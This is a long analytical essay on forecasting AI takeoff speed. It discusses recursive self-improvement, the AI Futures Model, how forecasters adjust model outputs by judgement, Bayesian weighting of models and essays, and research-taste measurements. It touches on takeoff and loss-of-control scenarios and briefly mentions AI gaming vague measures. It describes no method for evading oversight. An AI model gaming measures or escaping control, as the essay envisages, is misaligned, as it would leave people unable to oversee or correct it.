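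In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a feedback loop of this kind should either die out or explode, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Davidson and Houlden's rule for doubling times supports this in the long run, since the doubling time stays constant only if r is exactly 1. But both outcomes may be hard to tell from steady progress for a long time. If p is 0.3, ten doublings make software a thousand times as efficient, yet the doubling time falls by only about 17 percent if r is 1.1 and rises by only 26 percent if r is 0.9.

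Yudkowsky would not have objected in principle to such a check. The 2013 paper recommends writing the returns as explicit curves, so that each side can say which curves history has ruled out. In 2021 he objected to a calculation whose main quantity had no known connection to the outcome.

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues from how people develop technology. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and a somewhat worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. A somewhat worse version of transformative AI would already be enormously valuable, so the world should be changing fast before the most powerful AI exists. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is superb at it.

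Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse AI would be only slightly less useful. If one last ingredient made all the difference, an AI without it might be almost worthless. His opponents often cite chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have nothing like our technology. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, while AI companies select for usefulness at every step.

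In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of Davidson's 2023 report argues that because AI is designed differently from the brain, it should become useful in many fields before it surpasses people in all of them. A larger chimpanzee brain, by contrast, would probably have overtaken ours in everything at about the same time. The reviewer does not consider this argument conclusive, because AI that was far ahead in enough fields might make up for its weaknesses in others.

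METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is what one would expect at Christiano's mediocre stage. But his 2018 argument gives only the order of events, not whether the weaker AI comes ten years or ten weeks before the stronger. It is therefore consistent with what he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in November 2026, in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. His prediction about economic output is easier to refute. It could fail if superintelligence arrived that soon and quickly transformed the economy, because world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years.

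### Techniques that the equations leave out

The reviewer thought Davidson's report was close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, but compared the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. Davidson's model treats better software as a gain in efficiency, so that a task takes less computing than before. The reviewer said this misses advances like *chain of thought*, a technique in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique changes how the language model uses its computing, and a measure of how much computing an old task takes does not capture that change. The reviewer would not have been shocked if another such trick led to AGI within a few years.

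A modeller can fix part of this by changing an equation. Effective compute applies the same software factor to a small training run as to a large one. The reviewer cites measurements that contradict this. As training runs grow, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves faster than an older design called the LSTM. If C is the computing used to train a transformer and C₀ is the amount at which the two designs perform equally well, an LSTM needs

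C₀ · (C/C₀)^1.18

to match it. With C₀ at about 3.5 × 10^18 operations, the transformer's advantage is about tenfold for a training run of 10^24 operations and about 1,400-fold for one of 10^36. A model that carried the tenfold figure forward would be too low by a factor of about 150. With three such changes of design before AGI, the error would be several million.

This correction was possible only because researchers had already built and measured both designs. Nobody could have included chain of thought in a quantitative model before someone thought of it. Someone reasoning informally can still say that a new kind of technique may arrive, but this is a weak forecast without some idea of how likely it is.

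The reviewer's overall view was also easier to express in words than as a median, because a median would fall between two possibilities and describe neither. Takeoff could be much faster and sooner than Davidson predicted if new tricks arrive. Otherwise it could be slower, because Davidson may have underestimated how much more computing the hardest tasks need than the easiest.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

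Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's report, but much of his argument concerns mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

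Patel accepts that AI has made most of this progress on well-specified problems whose solutions can be checked. Solving such problems is only part of mathematicians' work, because they also want new concepts and theories. But AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes training more efficient or the resulting models better, and they can test that. Patel concludes that the skill AI has shown in mathematics will be even more valuable in AI research. Improved learning methods also tend to help with many tasks, so AI that is good at little except research could produce AI that is good at nearly everything.

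The argument fails if AI research is less like solving set problems than Patel thinks. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game, and in finding training data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that reasoning models, which developers first worked out on school mathematics and simple coding, later proved useful far more widely.

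Patel commissioned a study of progress between 2019 and 2026 in *pre-training*, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which required no expertise outside machine learning. If AI can do that work too, the finding partly answers the commenter who told Davidson that automated researchers cannot find a second internet.

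Patel's comparison is less convincing when it comes to the resources needed to check results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may have to run a new method for months on a large share of its chips to learn whether it works at full scale. Chan and colleagues' second friction, the need for chips and data, therefore affects AI research much more than mathematics.

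Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and little new outside data. He did not think the evidence justified much confidence that it can, and put the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

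Neither derived these figures from a calculation in the debate, but a model helps to interpret Erdil's. He described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden got ten years of progress within four months in 12 percent of their runs and within a year in 18 percent, all assuming that AI can already do all the research. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent also allows for AI not reaching that stage within three years, so his probability of an explosion once AI does reach it must be at least as high, and is probably higher. Although he was the sceptic in the debate, he may therefore put the chance of an explosion from that stage above the model's estimate.

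### The case against informal argument

People who know the subject well can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel does not dispute this, but takes it as a sign of how much AI can achieve without those abilities. A good forecasting record does not settle the matter either. Naam, who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people did, makes a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

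People often disagree about AGI takeoff because they start from different assumptions. The philosopher Dan Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare and require extraordinary evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he finds the arguments for imminent superintelligence persuasive enough to take seriously but remains sceptical.

Yudkowsky rejects a cruder form of this scepticism, that anyone unsure about AGI should move their forecast later. He points out that someone whose median was 50,000 years away would have a very wide range of dates, but would also be about 99 percent sure that AGI would not arrive in the next thousand years, which few people would call modest. He is right that doubt alone does not favour a later date. Williams's principle, by contrast, is a claim about how often the world changes so drastically, and an informal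 argument gives no agreed way to weigh that claim against a rapid advance in mathematics.

People also use key terms differently. When Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Christiano uses the word for AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that they would have little chance of controlling. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss timelines, including AI taking over AI research, a visible change in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. These could be years apart. Modellers can also be vague, but they have to choose an event to compute a date.

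Williams argues that even the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of what is coming, not its direction. Many people agree about the direction, and informal argument is enough to establish it. But a takeoff forecast has to estimate the speed, and readers need to know how much each consideration counts towards that estimate. Patel never says how much mathematics and METR's report each moved his forecast, so if METR halved its estimate, his readers could not work out what his new date should be.

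## Correcting a model's output by judgement

Forecasters who want readers to see how much each consideration counted, as Patel's readers cannot, do not have to accept a model's answer as it stands. They can compute an answer and then adjust it for whatever the equations leave out. The AI Futures Project did this when it released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, and it published the figures from before and after. Eli Lifland's were:

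| | Model's output | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for full coding automation | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for the same milestone | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the dates later mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found. He had adjusted for the same reason in April 2025, when the earlier model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He gave this reason less weight the second time, because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The model also assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, but he guessed that a data shortage would slow progress a little if companies could not fully rely on artificially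 generated data.

He adjusted takeoff in the opposite direction, making it faster. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and manufacture of chips, or automate the wider economy. These changes take longer than software research, so they affect the three-year figure more than the one-year figure. Even if improvements in research taste alone could not keep progress accelerating, extra chips might still bring superintelligence within three years. Lifland also thought that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. He expected undiscovered mistakes to point towards a slower takeoff, but thought the reasons for a faster one were stronger.

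Daniel Kokotajlo was at first unsure whether to move the model's dates earlier or later. He mostly deferred to the model over his intuition that events would happen sooner, and then added a year to its dates, which gave 2030 for full coding automation and 2031 for AI that replaces all human AI researchers. Benchmark scores had been rising faster since 2024, but he suspected the speed-up was temporary. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they could not keep expanding it at that rate once it used most of their training compute. He also wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates. He then widened his range in both directions, to a 9 percent chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050.

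For takeoff, Kokotajlo shifted some probability by eye from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end. He also questioned the model's link between early AGI and fast takeoff. If AGI comes late, takeoff might still be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of correction. They were writing about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that when experts calculate the probability of an event, they really calculate its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. Then

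P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

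The same formula can reproduce Lifland's one-year figure. The weights here are invented for illustration, and he did not calculate it this way. Suppose the model gives 26 percent, it is 60 percent likely to be sound, and an informal estimate for the case where it is flawed is 36 percent:

0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 36% = 15.6% + 14.4% = 30%

Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters when the calculated probability is moderately high, but they have in mind arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. With a 40 percent chance of a flaw, the corrected probability could be as low as 15.6 percent, if superintelligence certainly would not arrive within the year when the model is flawed, or as high as 55.6 percent, if it certainly would. The forecaster's judgement determines where in that 40-point range the answer falls.

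No takeoff model is correct in every detail, so a "sound" one can only be adequate, by which Ord and colleagues mean precise enough for the question. A climate model may be adequate for global temperatures but not for local ones. Similarly, a takeoff model that omits chip manufacture may be adequate for forecasting one year ahead but not three. Lifland's figures imply a minimum chance that the model is inadequate for each forecast. Even if superintelligence were certain to come within three years whenever the model was inadequate, raising the three-year figure from 43 percent to 60 would require a chance of inadequacy of 17/57, or about 30 percent. The same calculation for the one-year figure, which rises from 26 percent to 30, gives 4/74, or about 5 percent.

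Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts and multiply their probabilities. The background theory must be adequate, the model must apply it adequately, and the calculation must be correct. Probabilities of 90, 70 and 95 percent, for example, give about 60 percent overall. The AI Futures Project has made calculation errors, such as the bug in its April 2025 model, and modelling errors, such as leaving out the time needed to retrain AI. Experts make modelling errors even in well-understood fields. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

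### What judgement can spoil

The chance that a model is sound is itself a guess, and this guess matters more the further the informal estimate is from the model's result. In the illustration they are only ten points apart, so changing the chance of soundness from 60 percent to 40 or 80 moves the answer to 32 or 28 percent. If the informal estimate were 80 percent instead of 36, the same change would move the answer to 58 or 37 percent. People who strongly disagree with a model can therefore keep most of their original opinion by assigning it a low chance of being sound.

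Correcting a model's output by judgement could bring back the bias that the model was supposed to remove. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants or expects, and a forecaster who chooses which omissions to correct can favour those that lead to that answer. Lifland corrected for the automation of chip production, which speeds takeoff up. Another forecaster could start with the data bottleneck outside AI research that Tadepalli finds plausible, which would slow takeoff down. The model leaves out both factors, so it cannot show which has the larger effect.

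A forecaster who adjusts a model's output may also count the same factor twice. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo for the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026, wondered whether AI's poor judgement and misalignment would hold back the automation of coding. He noticed that these problems were already limiting how much AI helped programmers. The model extended the trend in that help, so its forecast already partly reflected these problems.

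Leaving a model's output unadjusted is also a judgement, because it sets P(A) to 1 and so assumes that the model left out nothing important. Lifland knew that his model omitted the automation of chip production, so presenting its 43 percent as his own belief would have meant ignoring something he thought important. Judgement also affects the unadjusted output through the choice of inputs. The August update concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland did see the results of a simplified model before he set some of his inputs.

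Forecasters can rely less on adjustments if they add independent arguments, because several arguments are less likely to all be flawed than any one alone. In August, Kokotajlo found that time horizons, the speed-up of coding by AI, and AI company revenue all led to about the same date for full coding automation, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that full coding automation requires. They share the rest of the model, and the same person chose the inputs, so their agreement does little to protect against a mistake in the shared part. The final forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also still differed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of full coding automation by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90 percent until October 2070.

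### How the adjustments have fared

Since METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters have expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, full coding automation will also come by then, and Lifland's December 2025 adjustment, from the model's late 2030 to a median of mid-2032, was in the wrong direction.

If superhuman coders arrive in 2027, the April model's date would prove closer than Halstead's own. His main reason for the adjustment, which he repeated in August 2026, would also lose its support. His August adjustment has the same problem. He lowered the model's chance of full coding automation by January 2030 from 70 percent to 60 because he thought 70 was too confident.

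These forecasts are judged against later forecasts, so the verdict could change again. Tadepalli thinks that computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, which would make the acceleration weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Even so, the episode counts against moving a date later merely because a model may contain unknown mistakes, since those could make its date too early or too late. A forecaster needs some reason to think the date is too early. Halstead had such a reason for takeoff, because real AI research has many more steps than the model, and some of them may have to happen in sequence. Without such a reason, it makes more sense to widen the range in both directions, as Kokotajlo did in December after adding his year.

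Lifland's takeoff adjustment looks better so far. He and his colleagues now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which would mean a fast takeoff. But he may turn out to be right about the speed for a different reason than the one he gave. He had raised his chances of a fast takeoff mainly because of chip production and the wider economy, while the new forecasts rely mostly on evidence that AI research itself has accelerated.

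### Adjustments that others can check

An adjustment is easier to check if the forecaster writes it down before the outcome is known, states how much each reason changes the forecast, and keeps the model's original figure for comparison. Halstead came closest to this in August. He allowed for the automation of chip production by giving every simulated takeoff a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He allowed for unknown delays by giving each takeoff a 25 percent chance of having to last at least six months.

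These rules change an eight-year takeoff to two years in a quarter of cases and to five years in another quarter, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Before Halstead's separate adjustment for the date of coding automation, they halve the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years and reduce its probability of one shorter than six months by a quarter. Halstead wrote that automating chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", but halving their probability does that only if the model already gave them a fairly low probability. Anyone can work out these effects and find the mismatch because Halstead published his rules, whereas nobody can check Kokotajlo's adjustment by eye in the same way.

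Itemising an adjustment also lets a forecaster withdraw part of it. Lifland added a delay of about a year and a half to account for both undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. If artificially generated data turn out to work well, he should remove the part for data shortages, and readers can do the same only if they know how large that part was.

A forecaster's private reasons are even harder to check. In December, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, and said he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months. But someone who already expects to move their forecast earlier has a reason to do so immediately. His median did move earlier by April, though the AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to public evidence about AI's coding ability.

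To find out whether judgement improved on the model, someone has to score both forecasts. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If superintelligence arrives within three years of full coding automation, the model's 43 percent will score 0.32 and Lifland's 60 percent will score 0.16. If it does not, the model will score 0.18 and Lifland 0.36.

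In fields with many repeated cases, researchers can test whether people improve on formulas by overriding them. There will probably be only one takeoff, and forecasters could not tell from a single outcome whether an adjustment succeeded through good judgement or luck. They would have to test their adjustments on more frequent events, such as benchmark results, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario on figures like these. To test their adjustments too, they would need to record two predictions for each figure, one from the model and one after judgement.

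## When a calculation is evidence

Forecasters who record a model's figure beside their own will eventually learn which was closer, but until then they have to decide how much weight to give the model's. A simple argument suggests they should give it none, because a calculation only works out what its assumptions already imply. Davidson and Houlden's four lines of code turn an initial speed-up, r, p and a ceiling into years of progress without adding any new fact about AI. Someone who accepts the inputs and equations is already committed to the answer, even if they haven't worked it out, and someone who rejects them has no reason to believe it.

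### Finding out what one's beliefs imply

The argument would be right if people saw every consequence of what they believe. I. J. Good, who made the 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, for example, the rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, but a player may reasonably think a forced win 50 percent likely at first glance and 95 percent likely after ten minutes of calculation.

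Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it requires a rational person to be certain of every logical truth. The philosopher Daniel Garber thought this requirement absurd. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), he says that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

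Garber was trying to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence that another philosopher, Clark Glymour, had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so Einstein learned nothing new about Mercury, yet he had good reason to become more confident. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned something about the theory, namely that it implied the anomaly. Garber therefore treats "the theory implies the evidence" as a statement that people can be unsure of, like any other. He gives an example with these starting probabilities, where the evidence itself is already certain:

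| | Theory implies the evidence | Theory does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 30% | 10% |
| Theory is false | 10% | 50% |

The theory starts with a probability of 40 percent. If someone then works out that the theory implies the evidence, only the first column remains, and the probability rises to 30/40, or 75 percent. If they work out that it doesn't, the probability falls to 10/60, or about 17 percent.

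Garber proves that such starting probabilities are consistent, but he doesn't prove that everyone should have them. Colin Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that Garber's approach cannot solve Glymour's puzzle and that ordinary probability theory can. But a forecaster doesn't need a solution to the puzzle, because people can be unsure what their beliefs imply and should change their minds when they find out.

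Gould and Bostock's calculation about waiting periods was informative in this way. Gould and Bostock collected no new data about AI, but readers could discover from the calculation that their expectations of the policy conflicted with a takeoff model they accepted.

The calculation doesn't determine which belief to give up. Garber notes that someone who discovers an implication can restore consistency by becoming less confident in the hypothesis or more confident in its consequence. When the December 2025 model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition, he mostly gave up the intuition, but another person might reasonably have concluded that one of the equations was wrong. Also, once a reader understands what the assumptions imply, ten thousand more simulation runs make the percentages steadier but give no further reason to believe them.

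A model can also inform people through its measured parameters. Davidson and Houlden's r started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which was 1.4. If that estimate had been half as large, the same adjustments would have produced an r well below 1, and the model's central forecast would have been a speed-up that soon fades. No measurement could have changed the model's ceiling in the same way, because most of its upper limits were guesses. Guessed inputs can still help people learn what their guesses imply, but they add no observations of the world.

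### How far a result should move a belief

Probability theory has a rule for how much a result should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true) / (chance of the result if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 30 percent probability, or odds of 3 to 7, and a new model then predicts one. If a model built this way has a 60 percent chance of predicting a fast takeoff when one is coming and a 20 percent chance when one is not, the ratio is 3. The odds become 9 to 7, and the reader's probability rises to 56 percent. If the chances are 60 and 50 percent, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 34 percent.

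This rule does not use the percentage that the model produces. A simulation in which 90 percent of runs end in a fast takeoff might deserve a ratio of 3 or of 1.2, depending on how easily the result could have been different. Nobody can measure the two chances directly, since that would require many takeoffs and many models, but a reader can look for things that would bring the two chances closer together.

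One such thing is the freedom to tune. Suppose the modeller expects a fast takeoff, and let t be the chance that the modeller keeps adjusting the free parameters until the model predicts one, whatever the truth is. Otherwise the model works as before, with chances of 60 and 20 percent. The ratio is then

(t + 0.6(1 − t)) / (t + 0.2(1 − t))

| Chance of tuning (t) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a "fast" result |
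|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 56% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 36% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 31% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

Tuning need not be dishonest. Looking for bugs only when the answer seems wrong has the same effect on the ratio as deliberate tuning. The number of free parameters matters less here than whether the modeller set them while looking at the answer. Garber has a similar rule for scientific theories, under which a theory earns no extra credit for explaining evidence it was designed to explain.

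The possibility of tuning does not weaken a result the modeller didn't want. If this modeller reports a slow takeoff, no tuning took place, so the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, whatever the value of t, and the reader's probability should fall from 30 to 18 percent. By this standard, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model deserved more weight when it was published than the April one, because its dates were later than Kokotajlo expected, while the April dates were close to what the modellers already believed. The December model still turned out to be misleading, because it underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

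The ratio also approaches 1 if the form of the equations produces nearly the same answer whatever the data. An example is the curve that reaches infinity within 45 months from any starting time horizon.

### The same test for an essay

The same test applies to informal arguments, and selecting them has the same effect as tuning a model. Suppose a writer arguing for a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance of producing a persuasive essay if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If an essay picked at random is persuasive, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a reader's probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 46 percent.

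Most people read essays that others recommend, not essays picked at random. Suppose twenty writers try independently and the reader sees only the best result. The chance that at least one essay is persuasive is 1 − 0.8^20, or 99 percent, if a fast takeoff is coming, and 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, if it is not. The ratio is about 1.13, so the reader's probability of a fast takeoff should rise only to about 33 percent. The best essay on the other side is also weak evidence. The reader would learn much more by reading all twenty. If exactly four were persuasive, the ratio would be about 2.4 and the probability would rise to 51 percent.

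This applies to the mere fact that someone wrote a persuasive essay. An essay can also point out a consequence the reader had missed, and its content then deserves weight however the reader came across it. Karnofsky's argument that a brute-force method sets a rough upper bound on the date of transformative AI does this without any new measurement.

People also share models with striking results more than models with dull ones, but readers are more likely to notice a tuned model than a one-sided essay. They can change the model's inputs within a reasonable range and see whether the conclusion reverses. With an essay, they would have to write the opposing case themselves, and if they failed, it might only be because they are worse writers.

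### Agreement between models

A model with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a reader's probability from 30 percent to 56 percent. If a second model has the same ratio and is independent of the first, the combined ratio is 9 and the probability should rise to 79 percent. If the second model only repeats the first in different notation, the probability should stay at 56 percent.

Biologists have argued about such agreement since the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that a faithful model of how populations live and evolve might need a hundred equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that share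 a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." This method became known as *robustness analysis*.

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One model has only a few distinct environments and assumes that every type of organism copes equally well with departures from its ideal conditions. Another has a continuous range of environments and drops that assumption. Both give the expected result, but they are used to find the best possible population and leave out genetics, so Levins added a third model with a simple genetic system, which also supported the result.

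He also gave an example of agreement that proved little. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, K is the number the environment can support, and r is here the population's natural growth rate, not the returns to software research. The equation implies that faster-growing species have smaller average populations when conditions fluctuate. A different model, with many predators and prey, gives the same result. But in both models a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended to assume. If predators remove a fixed fraction p of the population, the first model gives the opposite result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

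Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to the whole method of treating agreement among models as evidence. If we knew that one of the models was true, a result they all shared would have to be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, and agreement among false models is not an observation. Data support a result equally well whether one model implies that result or ten do. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that it had seemed obvious to him that an inference becomes more reliable when several models lead to it. He also complained that his critics had treated models as finished objects, while he had been describing a process of building and revising them.

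Orzack and Sober are right that agreement between models adds no data, but it can remove a reason for doubt. If someone distrusts a result because of one unrealistic simplification, and another model gives the same result without it, they learn that the simplification was not responsible. This is the kind of logical learning Garber described. Any evidence for the assumptions the models share then supports the result more strongly. Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), also defends the method against Orzack and Sober, arguing that robust theorems have some confirmation.

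Ord's two equations for software progress illustrate the difference. Both produce faster-than-exponential growth, but only one makes A infinite on a definite date. Their agreement on faster-than-exponential growth is not evidence that better software feeds back into research strongly enough to outweigh rising difficulty, because both equations assume it. Testing that assumption requires measuring how good AI is becoming at research.

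### A measurement of research taste

Until October 2026, forecasters had to set the AI Futures Model's input for research taste by judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It uses eight tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each attempt, the AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

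The score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needed 40 hours on one chip to reach a result and the AI needed 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 AI models tested, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

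Jaffe and Sherburn then put this trend into the AI Futures Model. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points. With the faster rate, improvements in taste alone kept accelerating research in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

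This is more informative than another forecaster's guess because the measurement could have been disappointing. Jaffe and Sherburn also had little freedom to tune the answer, since someone else had already chosen the takeoff model and the other inputs. But the interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so the measurement favours a faster rate without ruling out Kokotajlo's earlier guess of 8. The figure of 88 percent uses only the central estimate.

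The result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead of the computing needed to reach a given score, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The compute multiplier fits the takeoff model's equations better, since the model treats taste as a way to get more out of each experiment, but choosing it was still a judgment.

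Forecasters still have to judge whether the trend will continue and whether it also holds at AI companies, where experiments are far larger and success is harder to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models roughly halved. Both fell by a similar proportion, which gives no reason to think that the rate of improvement would differ, but this result comes from only four tasks. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks can hardly show whether AI is catching up with humans at producing such components.

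The result also affects Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Their estimate of AI's effect on research productivity fell below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but they had left research taste for later work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that adding it could raise the total above the threshold for most of the plausible range of the return to better researchers, but only if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

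### A speed-up inferred from code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from a published figure how much AI was helping researchers at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the amount of code each engineer added to the company's codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, read and talk to one another. Kwa assumed that research output is a blend of code and everything else, like Davidson and Houlden's blend of labour and chips. If code output rises by a factor M, the other work stays the same, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, their total output rises by

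U = M^β

If M is 8 and β is one half, U is √8, or about 2.8, which means AI helps as much as if every researcher worked 2.8 times as fast.

This blend fixes how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, so Kwa tried other degrees of substitution. He assumed that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding itself | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
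|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simple blend) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code must come from an enormous gain in coding speed, which frees a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough for the same rise.

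This stability is partly luck. Near an elasticity of 1, a small change in the elasticity changes the answer by an amount proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. The expression is 0.08 when M is 8, but it would be about 1.5 if M were 20, and the answer would then depend heavily on the elasticity.

All three rows also share the assumptions most open to doubt. Kwa set β at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give a speed-up of 1.9, and 0.7 would give 4.3. The formula also treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports that Anthropic has called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement". AI often uses more lines for the same function or writes code nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspected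 that the real increase was closer to 2.5 times, which would reduce the researcher's speed-up to about 1.6. Kwa thought such large corrections unlikely and settled on a central estimate of 2.5 for the speed-up. He left out help with tasks other than coding, which would raise that estimate.

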